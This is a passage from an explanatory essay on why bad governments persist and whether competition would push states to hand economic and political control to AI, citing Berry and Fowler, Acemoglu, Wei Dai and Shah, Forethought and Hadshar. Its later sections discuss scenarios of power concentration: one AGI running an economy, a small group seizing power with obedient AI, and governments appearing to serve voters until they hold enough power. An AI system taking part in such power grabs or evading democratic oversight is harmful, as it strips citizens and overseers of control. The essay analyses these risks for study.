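Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that uses all leaders, including those who did not die in office. They measure how much of the variation in growth is associated with differences between leaders. Some association will arise by chance, because a leader may happen to serve during a boom. So they shuffle the order in which a country's leaders served, keep each leader's time in office the same length, and measure again. If leaders matter, the true order should explain growth better than most of the shuffled ones.

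Suppose a country grows by 4, 4 and 1 per cent in three successive years, and its first leader served for two of them. Differences between the two leaders explain all the variation in growth in the true order, but would explain only a quarter if the second leader had served first. One such country is not enough to draw a conclusion, because its leaders can be ordered in only two ways. With many countries and thousands of shuffles, the test can distinguish the effect of leaders from chance.

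Berry and Fowler found that national leaders made a difference, and more so in autocracies than in democracies. American governors influenced crime and public finances but not their state's overall prosperity. Sports coaches clearly affected their teams' performance, but there was little evidence that chief executives affected their companies' performance, which fits Alchian's account of firms rather well.

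The test can go wrong if leaders lose office because of bad results they didn't cause. If voters dismiss a president after every slump, presidents will look different even if all are equally able. Simulations suggested that this bias was small. There is a more serious disagreement about democracies, where Berry and Fowler report that Easterly and Pennings, using another method, found that leaders' effects on growth vary at least as much as in autocracies. Growth varies more in autocracies, but Easterly and Pennings attribute a smaller share of that variation to leaders.

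Some rulers cite economic growth as a reason to keep power. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper, gives Deng Xiaoping, Augusto Pinochet, Lee Kuan Yew and Paul Kagame as examples of leaders whose reputations rest partly on fast growth. If much of an autocracy's growth has causes other than its ruler, a decade of fast growth is weak evidence that the country needs that ruler.

### How one veto can protect the worst government

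So far the difficulty has been that voters can't tell good governments from bad ones. *Political Selection and Persistence of Bad Governments* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2009) shows that a bad government can last even if everybody knows exactly how bad it is.

A small version of the model has six people, whose competence scores are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Any three can form a government, and its quality is the sum of their scores. Everyone benefits from a better government, but each person cares even more about being in it, and they all think ahead. A new government needs support from a majority of the population, and perhaps the consent of some members of the present government.

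If no consent is needed, the majority installs the three people rated 6, 5 and 4, the best possible team, with a total of 15. No other government can survive, because most people would vote to replace it.

Now suppose that one member of the present government must agree to any change, and that the country starts with the worst team, 3, 2 and 1. Replacing 1 with 6 would improve the government. But 6 could then consent to a second change, replacing 3 and 2 with 5 and 4. Because 3 and 2 can foresee this, they refuse to let 6 in. Every other improvement fails in the same way, so the worst team governs forever.

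| Members who must consent | Where the country ends up | Quality |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 6, 5 and 4 | 15 |
| 1 | 3, 2 and 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 3 and 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3, 2 and 1 | 6 |

The country does better when two members must consent to a change than when only one must. With two required, members 2 and 3 can safely replace 1 with 6, because 6 can't remove either of them without the other's consent. If all three must consent, nothing changes, because no member will agree to lose his own job. Reducing incumbents' power therefore doesn't always improve the government, unless they are left with no special power at all.

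More democratic rules do help when circumstances change. Suppose member 3 learns new skills and now scores 4.5. He now belongs in the best team, so he no longer fears reform and will consent to it. The worst government then falls if one member's consent is enough, but if all three must agree, the other two still block the change. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that democracy's advantage may lie more in adapting to new conditions than in performing well under fixed ones. By similar reasoning, a king who is certain to keep his throne may bring in able ministers more readily than a junta whose members all fear for their places.

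The model gives a plausible reason why some authoritarian governments keep competent technocrats out. It is too optimistic about democracy in implying that removing every veto would guarantee the best government, because real voters can't see competence scores. It is also too pessimistic about replacing incumbents, who in real democracies usually have advantages that voters do overcome, such as publicity and money, rather than an outright veto.

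### Buying officials' votes

Elections can also leave an inefficient administration in place because the people who work in it vote. *Emergence and Persistence of Inefficient States* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2006) describes a country where a rich minority rules but expects democracy. Under democracy, the poor majority will want higher taxes and more public services. Collecting taxes requires officials, and the rich can decide how closely the state supervises these officials.

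A state that supervises its officials badly has to pay them extra, so that they have something to lose if it catches them shirking. Close supervision would be cheaper, because officials would then do their jobs for an ordinary wage. Once in power, the poor would end the extra pay, since efficient officials would collect more tax at a lower cost. Officials who want to keep it therefore vote with the rich.

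In a hypothetical electorate of 40 rich and 60 poor voters, the rich win by 51 votes to 49 if 11 of the poor have government jobs and side with them. If the state needs only 6 officials, the rich have a reason to hire 5 more. The country ends up with too many officials, paid too much, and few public services, even though its elections are free.

The arrangement works only if inequality is large, because otherwise the rich would have little to fear from democracy. The officials' extra pay must be high enough to win their votes but cost the rich no more than redistribution would. Officials must also care about their future income.

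As the Communist Party's challenge grew in the 1950s, Italy's Christian Democrats expanded a disorganised public administration that rewarded their supporters. In Senegal, public employment grew while President Léopold Senghor allowed more political competition, and his Socialist Party stayed in power. Brazil had about 4 million public employees in the early 1980s, and its traditional parties won votes even in the poorest districts of Rio de Janeiro.

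These cases fit the model, but parties also create jobs for reasons unrelated to protecting the rich. Patronage did not keep either party in power permanently. Senegal's Socialists lost the presidency in 2000, and Italy's Christian Democrats collapsed in the early 1990s amid corruption trials. However, the slowness of Italian courts suggests that removing the party was easier than repairing the administration.

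### Countries where voters have never changed the government

In much of the world, elections have rarely removed governments. *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (Przeworski, 2014) analysed more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that peaceful changes of government through elections were relatively uncommon. In his 2018 book *Why Bother with Elections?*, Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections up to 2008 and 577 through coups. He also found that 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never changed the governing party through an election.

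Since 2008, voters have replaced a government for the first time in Bhutan (2013), Nigeria (2015), the Gambia (2016), Malaysia (2018), the Seychelles (2020) and Botswana (2024). South Sudan, independent since 2011, has joined the countries where voters have never done this. A few cases, such as Tunisia, are harder to classify, so the number of these countries in 2026 is probably around 60.

The first peaceful change of government is the hardest, because a ruler who has never lost can't be sure that his opponents will let him live in peace or return to office. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh accepted defeat, changed his mind a week later and left only when West African troops crossed the border. Each peaceful change makes the next more likely. In the LSE article, Przeworski estimates that a country needs five to nine such changes before its elections are safe from constitutional breakdown.

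A government that replaces an authoritarian one may hold elections and still tightly restrict the opposition. Haggard and Kaufman note in *Democratization During the Third Wave* that many of the later transitions from authoritarian rule, perhaps most, produced governments of this kind.

### When bad policy keeps a ruler in office

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argued in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that a ruler may stay in power because he governs badly. In their theory, this depends on how many people's support he needs. Suppose he has $1 billion, which he could spend on roads worth $400 to every inhabitant. If he needs the support of 5 million voters, he could give each of them only $200 in cash, so roads are the better choice. If he needs the support of only 1,000 generals and officials, he can give each of them $1 million, which would keep their loyalty better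 than roads would.

His supporters also have reason to stay loyal. If a rival could choose his own 1,000 from a million party members, someone who helped the rival take power would have little chance of joining the new inner circle. A ruler in this position may reject a reform that would make the country richer, such as abolishing import licences, because he uses them to reward his friends.

The theory explains why Mobutu's looting of Zaire didn't quickly drive him from power, but the statistical evidence for it is less convincing. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's tests had not properly separated the effect of the number of supporters a leader needs from the effect of democracy in general, and that many of the results weakened or disappeared when the tests did separate them.

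Casey Mulligan and Kevin Tsui are more optimistic about dictators. Mulligan and Tsui (2006), in *Political Competitiveness*, compare a government to an electricity company with a local monopoly. Only one company can supply the town at a time, but others may compete to take over its licence. A dictator who takes too much makes his job more attractive to rivals and loses popular support, so even one without visible challengers should tax far less than he could. In their model:

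value of ruling = (income from office − cost of blocking rivals) / (interest rate + yearly chance of overthrow)

Suppose a dictator takes $1 billion a year, spends $200 million of it on his secret police and has a 15 per cent chance each year of losing power. At 5 per cent interest, his position is worth $4 billion. Doubling his take to $2 billion gains him nothing if it raises the yearly chance of overthrow to 40 per cent, because his position is still worth $4 billion.

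The model implies that dictatorships and democracies may have similar pensions and taxes but differ in censorship, torture and other ways of keeping rivals out. It also suggests that foreign sanctions can backfire by making it less profitable to rule the country, so that fewer people try to overthrow the dictator.

Mulligan and Tsui disagree with Bueno de Mesquita mainly about whom a challenger has to please. If he needs the public, fear of him pushes a dictator towards better policies, but if he needs only some officers, the dictator can protect himself by paying them more. Mulligan and Tsui (2008), in *Political Entry, Public Policies, and the Economy*, cite a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik that favours the less optimistic view. Of 89 authoritarian rulers who lost power by irregular means between 1950 and 1990, only 6 fell to a popular uprising. Other contenders for power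 removed the rest. A rival from the elite may still want public support, but he doesn't need it the way an opposition party needs votes.

### Do recessions bring down autocrats?

Slumps make coups more likely. Jones and Olken cite a 1990 study by John Londregan and Keith Poole which found that high growth makes coups less likely, and a 1991 study which found that growth rates did little to predict how long leaders last. Both findings can be right, because a coup is only one way to lose power and most slumps don't lead to one.

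Indonesia and Zimbabwe show how much the result can vary. Suharto had ruled Indonesia for more than thirty years when the Asian financial crisis struck. The economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998, riots broke out in Jakarta, and he resigned in May after his ministers and the army's leaders withdrew their support. Indonesia held free elections the following year.

Zimbabwe's economy shrank by nearly half between 1999 and 2008, and inflation destroyed its currency. Robert Mugabe came second in the first round of the 2008 presidential election, but his supporters attacked the opposition until its candidate withdrew from the runoff. The army removed Mugabe in November 2017, when the economy was growing again, after he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, whom many officers wanted as his successor. Mnangagwa became president, and the same party remained in power.

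## Whether competition would push governments to hand control to AI

Competition has removed few states for being inefficient, and a bad economy is only one of many reasons why rulers fall. But well-run countries have usually grown only a few percentage points a year faster than badly run ones. If AI made that gap much wider, a country that refused to use AI fully might face pressure that no inefficient country has faced.

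### Emulated minds and national bans

An early version of the argument appears in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers software models of human brains that could do almost any mental work. A company could save such an emulation when it was rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The company could also test training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the most productive.

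An emulation that wanted to survive would resist deletion, so companies would prefer ones that accepted it. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expected companies to keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of the computers it ran on. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid other groups for computers, and those groups would disappear, much like the unprofitable firms Alchian described.

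A government could ban all this, but Shulman doubted that a ban in one country would last. He thought an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times larger after a year, while the economy of a country with a ban might have grown by 3 per cent. Governments with bans might then lift them, which would be selection by copying. If they refused, the country without a ban might become strong enough to disarm them.

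Countries have banned productive technologies before without such consequences. The European Union and most of its members restrict genetically modified crops, so European farmers grow hardly any, while most American, Brazilian and Argentine soybeans are genetically modified. European farming has survived, but these crops raise yields by perhaps a fifth. Shulman's argument depends almost entirely on the speed of growth, so Europe's experience is weak evidence about a technology that makes an economy thousands of times larger.

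Shulman also described how loyal copies could staff joint inspection teams to check that each country was keeping an agreement to restrict dangerous technology. Inspectors who returned to a saved state after each visit could not leak what they had seen. Countries that feared being overtaken might therefore find it easier to agree on limits, although they would have to agree before one of them was far ahead.

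### Does rivalry force countries to adopt technology?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a more general theory in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. It holds that groups that ignore a useful technology eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to groups that use it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that technology opens the door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many historians and sociologists of technology reject the idea that technology develops by its own logic, because when they study any invention closely they find people with competing plans. Nobody knew in advance what a bicycle would look like, for example. Dafoe thinks such choices matter in detail, but that over long periods rivalry limits which choices can last.

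A way of life can spread widely even if it makes the typical person worse off, and farming is probably the best example. Dafoe notes that early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. But farming fed many more people on the same land, and in most of Europe farmers from the Near East largely replaced or absorbed the hunter-gatherers.

That process took thousands of years, and the pressure to adopt technology has varied since. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade and travel from the 1630s and suffered little for it until American warships arrived in 1853. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that governments promote new technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states. Using about two centuries of data, they found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several states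 than when a few states held most of it. On this evidence, if AI made one country dominant, the others might feel less pressure to keep up with it, though no technology from those two centuries resembles AGI.

Adoption can be slow even when competitive pressure is strong. Electricity transformed military communications, transport and weapons, but it took decades to spread through the armed forces, and it helped most where the civilian economy already had electrical engineers and factories. A government that wanted to hand its administration to AI would first need power stations, data centres and technicians.

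### Why one AGI might run an economy more cheaply

Wei Dai began the 2019 discussion by asking why companies stop growing. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading the cost of a design over more sales. But people inside a company want different things, so managers have to monitor staff and bargain with departments that exaggerate their needs. The costs of monitoring and bargaining rise faster than the number of employees and eventually cancel the advantages of size.

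Copies of one AGI could avoid most of these problems because they would share the same values. A manager could find out how much a factory could produce by asking the copy that ran it. Nick Bostrom had similarly observed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI project would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe.

The largest gains might come from merging monopolies. Suppose one mine sells ore to one smelter, each unit of metal needs one unit of ore, and other costs are zero. At a price of $12 nobody buys metal, and each $1 off the price sells one more unit. If both companies maximise their own profits, the mine charges $6 per unit of ore and the smelter sells 3 units of metal at $9 each. Together they earn $27. A single owner would sell 6 units at $6 each and earn $36, so customers would also get more metal at a lower price. Today the costs of running a huge company might cancel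 out this gain.

Wei Dai concluded that the most productive economy might be one in which copies of a single AGI ran everything. Some countries might foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and outcompete countries that refused. If the AGI obeyed a supreme leader or a small group, they would keep political control even though AI ran the economy, and everyone else would lose it.

Shah found the argument convincing if AGI could reliably do what a particular person wanted. But he wrote that it would not apply to an economy of many specialised AI services, because services with different aims would still have to monitor and bargain with one another. He also doubted that different values were the main problem in large companies. In his experience, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complicated for any one person to understand.

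Wei Dai replied with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that each division of a giant company could work almost like an independent firm, while headquarters looked for the rare cases when coordinating them would help. Shah answered that such divisions would survive or fail together, so the owner could no longer learn from seeing which firms failed. Wei Dai pointed out that each division could keep separate accounts and close if it lost money. Shah accepted this, but noted that if every division were a monopoly, the owner would have nothing to replace a bad one with. By the end he thought conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with identical values could still coordinate badly.

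The Soviet economy suffered from both problems. Factory managers hid spare capacity because planners raised the next year's target when a factory produced more. AGI managers with shared values would have no reason to hide it. But planners also had few ways to discover what customers wanted, and inefficient factories rarely closed. Shared values alone would not solve either of these last two problems, so the Soviet failure is only partly relevant to a country run by one AGI.

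### What would make other countries follow?

Wei Dai first suggested that governments limit the size of companies because countries compete with each other and monopolies make today's economies less efficient. If AGI made giant companies more efficient, the same competition would push governments to remove the limits. Shah thought domestic politics explained most of these limits, and Wei Dai conceded that it explained them in part.

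The history of monopoly law supports Shah's view. American farmers and small businesses, angry at railways and companies such as Standard Oil, helped bring about the Sherman Act, the first federal law against monopolies, in 1890. German courts, by contrast, enforced agreements between companies to fix prices, and Germany's economy still grew faster than Britain's before 1914. The Allied occupation, not foreign competition, began dissolving Germany's cartels after 1945.

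Wei Dai's other example was Western interest in Soviet planning. There is good evidence that many people expected Soviet planning to succeed. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012.

Western governments copied only some of it. Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947 and its railways in 1948, and France adopted a national investment plan, but both kept a large private sector. They also had domestic reasons, including war damage and the memory of the Depression. Full central planning spread mainly to countries the Soviet army occupied or where communists won a civil war or revolution. The example supports Wei Dai's claim that apparent success abroad influences governments, but it doesn't show that economic rivalry alone can make democracies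 give up their economic system.

Countries may copy a policy before they know whether it works. Britain was able to reverse its nationalisation of coal mines and railways by selling them back to private owners in the 1990s. A government that had put its economy, police and army under one AGI might find such a mistake much harder to undo.

Shah granted that military competition would push countries towards centralised AGI, but doubted that anything else would remove the less efficient countries. The slow rate at which states have disappeared since 1816 supports his doubt. The military argument is also weaker than it would have been in 1700, because conquest of whole states has become rare. However, a large enough lead in weapons could make conquest easy again.

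### From disappearing to losing influence

Wei Dai then changed the claim. He wrote that inefficient countries would survive but control an ever smaller share of the world's resources and have little say in what happened to the universe.

Shah replied that this would influence governments only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument and were confident enough to act on it. A bankrupt firm closes whether or not its owner knows Alchian's theory, but the prospect of losing influence in a century puts no immediate pressure on a country.

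Wei Dai replied that he had oversimplified, and that the contest for the universe would be the last stage. Before that, leaders and voters would seek military power, diplomatic power and prestige for their own sake. Authoritarian governments would centralise for domestic reasons, and countries with weak monopoly laws would centralise through the market. If a few democracies resisted and fell far behind, they would have so little influence that "we might as well ignore them".

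The desire for power and prestige supplies some of the feedback that Shah found missing, because leaders can enjoy both while still in office. At the peak of the race to the Moon, the United States spent more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA. But a race for prestige favours impressive projects, which may not be efficient.

The desire for power also doesn't make every capable government adopt a powerful technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs but later dismantled them. Many others, such as Japan and Germany, have relied on American protection. But all the strongest military powers kept their weapons, and Wei Dai's argument requires only that the strongest countries centralise.

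The claim about lost influence is therefore more plausible than the claim that inefficient countries will disappear. But at past growth rates, a slower-growing country takes decades to fall to half its rival's size. AGI would have to widen the growth gap much further to make that country irrelevant in the same time.

### How a lead could grow by itself

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, describes how such a difference could arise without a war. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. If one economy is eight times the size of another and both grow tenfold, the larger is still eight times the size of the smaller.

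AGI might change this by letting countries turn output into workers. A rich country today can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more adults to operate them. With AGI and capable robots, it could build both. The new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, and some of them would do research that made all the others more productive. Growth would then keep speeding up. Forethought uses a simple formula for this:

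Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this formula an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

To compare two countries, it helps to turn the formula upside down:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

The reciprocal of output falls by the same amount each year in both countries. Suppose the larger economy starts at 8 and the smaller at 1. When the larger has grown tenfold, to 80, its reciprocal has fallen by 0.1125, from 0.125 to 0.0125. The smaller economy's reciprocal has also fallen by 0.1125, from 1 to 0.8875, so its output has grown by about 13 per cent, to 1.13 (1 ÷ 0.8875). The larger economy is now about 71 times the size of the smaller, up from 8 times.

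The table assumes that the larger economy grows at 3 per cent a year at the start.

| Larger economy has grown | Years taken | Smaller economy has grown | Lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not at all | 0 | 0% | 8 to 1 |
| Twofold | 17 | 7% | 15 to 1 |
| Tenfold | 30 | 13% | 71 to 1 |
| Hundredfold | 33 | 14% | 701 to 1 |

The smaller country becomes a tiny part of the world economy without ever being invaded or becoming poorer. This is what Wei Dai meant by surviving but losing influence.

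In this example the larger economy would become infinite after 33 years and four months, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that growth would probably stop speeding up when the feedback loop could not get any shorter, for instance because a robot factory needs a minimum time to build another. That limit alone wouldn't help the smaller country much, since it would still grow far more slowly than the larger one.

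A country that had fallen behind would benefit more from limits on technology, because it could catch up once the leader had discovered nearly everything useful. Forethought thinks the leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to take resources in space, where far more energy is available, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but a country with 90 per cent of world output might ignore it.

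The formula's main weakness is its assumption that larger economies grow faster, which isn't true today. Singapore and South Korea grew much faster than the United States for decades, mostly by using machines and methods that foreign companies had already developed. In the model, the lead widens only because each country has to grow from its own resources.

### Trade and the need for half the world

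That assumption fails when countries trade. Countries that trade freely share the benefits of each other's growth, so the formula applies to a trading bloc rather than to a single country. No country has more than a quarter of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025). If the United States had 25 per cent and refused to trade while everyone else traded with one another, the rest of the world would start with an economy three times as large. By the time the rest had grown tenfold, the American economy would have grown by only 43 per cent, and its share of world output would have fallen below 5 per cent.

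A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else by itself. With only a narrow majority, its lead would grow slowly. If a bloc with 51 per cent of world output cut off the other 49 per cent, it would have to grow a hundredfold to get a lead of 5 to 1.

Forethought thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output after developing AGI. It estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. An American share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output would bring it to 73 per cent.

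The size of Britain's rise depends heavily on the starting date. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output was about 3 per cent in 1700 and 9 per cent in 1870, so it rose only about threefold while Britain industrialised. An equivalent change would bring the United States' share to just over half. Even at its peak, Britain produced far less than the rest of the world combined.

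It is also unclear which country starts ahead. The American economy is the largest at market exchange rates, but China's is larger after adjusting for lower prices there. China also has far more factories, which may matter more if growth depends on building robots.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could form such a bloc without first increasing their share. But its members might fear being outgrown in turn. If 51 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together. The tariffs that the United States imposed on Canada and other allies in 2025 suggest that keeping it together would not be easy.

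### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. If the United States stopped trading with the rest of the world, it would have to rebuild this industry with much less than it has now.

Forethought accepts that a sudden break would greatly reduce output. In its example, every country's output falls to a third, and the leader's share stays the same only because the losses are proportionally equal. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output and the other countries have 40. If the leader's output falls to a third while theirs falls by half, each side ends up with 20 per cent of the original total, and the leader loses its majority.

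The growth rate determines how long the damage lasts. An economy that doubles every week would recover from a fall to one third of its output in about eleven days. At 3 per cent a year, recovery would take 37 years. A country that cut itself off early, while growth was still slow, would therefore lose a great deal of output, but one that waited until growth was fast would give others more time to benefit from its technology. Forethought considers a gradual separation more likely, in which the leader replaces foreign suppliers one by one and its output never falls.

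Suppliers would also have bargaining power. If ASML expected another country to develop AGI within six months, it could refuse the leader's offer and wait for a better one. The leader might then have to share its profits, which would slow its progress towards an overwhelming share of the world economy.

### How quickly followers copy

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy leaders. A leader has to discover new technology, while a follower can buy a product and take it apart, hire people who worked on it, or steal the plans.

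During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its technology. It banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, left for America in 1789 and was soon building spinning machines in Rhode Island. By 1900 the American economy was much larger than Britain's.

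AI companies have also struggled to keep their methods secret. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Forethought argues that the announcement made such systems easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download.

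Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This is one company's account of its competitors, but it shows why selling access to a model can help others catch up.

In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the best American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures cover only released models, and companies may use more capable ones internally before releasing them.

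Hardware has been much harder to copy than software. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China, and Chinese chipmakers are still well behind TSMC. Export controls have therefore slowed China down, but its AI companies have still stayed within about a year of the leaders.

How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how fast the leader's economy is growing. If two otherwise equal countries follow the same path seven months apart, the leader's economy will be less than 2 per cent larger when output grows by 3 per cent a year. It will be 50 per cent larger if output doubles every year, and 128 times as large if output doubles every month.

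Faster progress might also shorten the delay, but people who study this disagree about how much. One view is that if AI makes research a hundred times faster in the leading country, engineers elsewhere will still need months to take apart and understand a new product, which will be obsolete by the time they can make it. The opposing view is that followers would have AI too, and it could speed up copying as much as invention, perhaps reducing seven months to about two days.

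Both predictions could be right for different countries. A country without advanced AI would fall behind very quickly. A country with its own slightly weaker AI, or one that could buy access to the leader's, might keep up fairly well. Much would then depend on how the leader behaved. Its companies would want to sell their services abroad, especially where they could be combined with existing factories and skilled workers. Forethought gives the example of American AI that teaches German workers to build better robots in German factories. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation and the government could tax them.

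To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought doubts that it would do so consistently, because Americans would also become poorer and many would object to cutting off other democracies. It thinks such an attempt is more likely if a small group seizes power with the help of obedient AI, or if an alliance extends today's chip controls against authoritarian countries.

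### Would growth really speed up so much?

Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason is that tasks depend on each other. If AI did four-fifths of the work in an economy instantly and for free, but people still had to do the other fifth in the same proportions as before, output could grow at most fivefold. Further growth would then depend on how quickly people could do their share. Laws, building permits and clinical trials could limit growth in a similar way.

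Past technologies also offer little support for a sudden change. American output per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, despite the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total productivity by less than 0.7 per cent over ten years. His estimate doesn't refute Forethought's argument, because he considered only the limited share of tasks that AI could then profitably do, while Forethought assumes that machines will eventually do all physical and mental work. The most relevant disagreement is about whether and when such machines will exist.

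A country could lose a lot of influence even if growth did not keep speeding up. Suppose AGI raises growth from 3 to 30 per cent a year in any country that adopts it, and the larger country, which starts with a lead of 8 to 1, adopts it first. The lead rises to only about 9 to 1 if the smaller country follows seven months later, but to about 82 to 1 if it refuses for ten years. Countries that copied quickly would keep most of their relative position, so the pressure would fall mainly on countries that rejected the technology altogether.

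That pressure would be to use AI, which a country could do without giving it authority over the government. AI could run factories and laboratories while elected officials kept control of taxes, courts and the army. Competition would force officials to give up this control only if their decisions slowed growth enough to matter. In an economy that doubled every month, waiting a month for a parliamentary vote could mean losing a lot of output. In one that grew 30 per cent a year, the same wait would reduce output by about 2 per cent, even if growth stopped completely during that month.

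### Economies of scale without a lead in AI

In 2025 and 2026, people concerned about extreme concentrations of power disagreed about how much of the danger comes from the economies of scale Wei Dai described. Some thought these were the most important economic route for one country to dominate the others. Others thought they mattered only in combination with a large lead in AI, because if several countries had equally capable systems, each could discover that one AGI should run everything, and none would gain an advantage.

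The second view is more convincing as an argument about domination, but economies of scale favour large countries even when everyone has the same technology. China or the United States might gain more than Belgium from putting its economy under one AGI. Smaller countries could reduce this disadvantage by trading or by combining their economies.

But many governments could lose control to AI without one country dominating the rest. If every large country puts its economy under one AGI because the others are doing so, all of them will have centralised, even if none gets ahead. That would be selection by copying, which requires only that governments believe the arrangement is more efficient.

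Specialised AI systems that compete with one another might produce more new ideas than copies of a single AGI. Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. An economy run by copies of a single AGI could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

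Even if a single AGI is more efficient, the pressure to adopt it depends on whether it raises output once or makes output grow faster every year. If better coordination raised output once by a third, a country that refused to hand over control would be a quarter poorer than its rivals but would not fall further behind. Britain and France have produced roughly a quarter less per person than the United States for decades, and neither has had to adopt the American system of government. Wei Dai expected more than a one-off gain, because he thought a single AGI would also improve itself faster than a collection of separate AI services with conflicting interests. If he is right, a country that refused would fall further behind each year.

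## Whether elections can restrain a government that runs on AI

Rohin Shah suggested in his 2019 exchange with Wei Dai that voters might still decide what AI was for, even if rivalry pushed governments to rely on it. He thought pleasing voters might not be quite the right thing for countries to compete on, but that it "probably isn't too risky" if a government's AGI really tries to please them. He made an exception for the possibility that politicians would seem to serve voters until they had enough power, and then serve themselves.

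An AGI that tried to please voters would reflect their blind spots as well as their wishes. In the United States, it might neglect flood defences and aim for fast growth in election years, and it would probably time the growth better than any finance minister has. That would waste money, but voters could still vote the government out.

Elections can restrain a government that runs on AI only under three conditions. First, votes must decide who governs, and a new government must be able to change course. Second, voters must be able to judge the government's results. Third, the government must need voters' consent, because otherwise it could lose an election and stay in office.

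### Would a new government change anything?

Rose Hadshar, who studies extreme concentrations of power, doesn't expect the United States to take away the vote. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described a future in which parties use AI from large technology companies to select their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. In this future nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising bigger payments from the state. Voters are fairly content because they are getting richer, but a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

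Elections would still remove governments in that future, but policy might not change, as in Greece in 2015, when voters replaced the government and the policy continued. Selection also requires governments to differ. If both main parties used the same AI to draft laws and predict their effects, voters could replace every minister and most of the advice would stay the same. Britain already has a mild version of this problem because its permanent civil servants serve whichever party wins. But civil servants disagree with one another and some of them leak information, which copies of one model might not do.

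A government could also lose power to other users of AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways in which AGI could upset the balance between state and society. It could make the state so capable of surveillance that citizens can't resist it. Or companies and other groups could gain so much from AGI that the state can no longer govern them. In the second case, voters would still choose the government, but it would decide little.

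The computer scientist David Duvenaud thinks competition between countries would limit what any party could do. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that politicians would promise to keep humans in charge and then find no workable way to slow automation. Voters would be disappointed each time and choose someone who promised more. He compared this to nuclear weapons, saying that no country had ever held a referendum on whether to build them.

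Governments can let voters decide on powerful technologies, as Switzerland and Austria did with nuclear technology. In 1962 Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by about 65 to 35 per cent, though Switzerland never built any. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against starting a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. But Austria could get its electricity elsewhere at a modest cost. A country that refused AGI might give up far more, if AGI made other economies grow as fast as some people expect.

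### What governments have handed over so far

Governments have announced much more delegation of decisions to AI than they have carried out. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts, to free them from corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, and his government gave no details of how people would oversee its decisions. Until then, Diella had helped people use a government website and had helped issue about 36,600 documents there. In December prosecutors had the head of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

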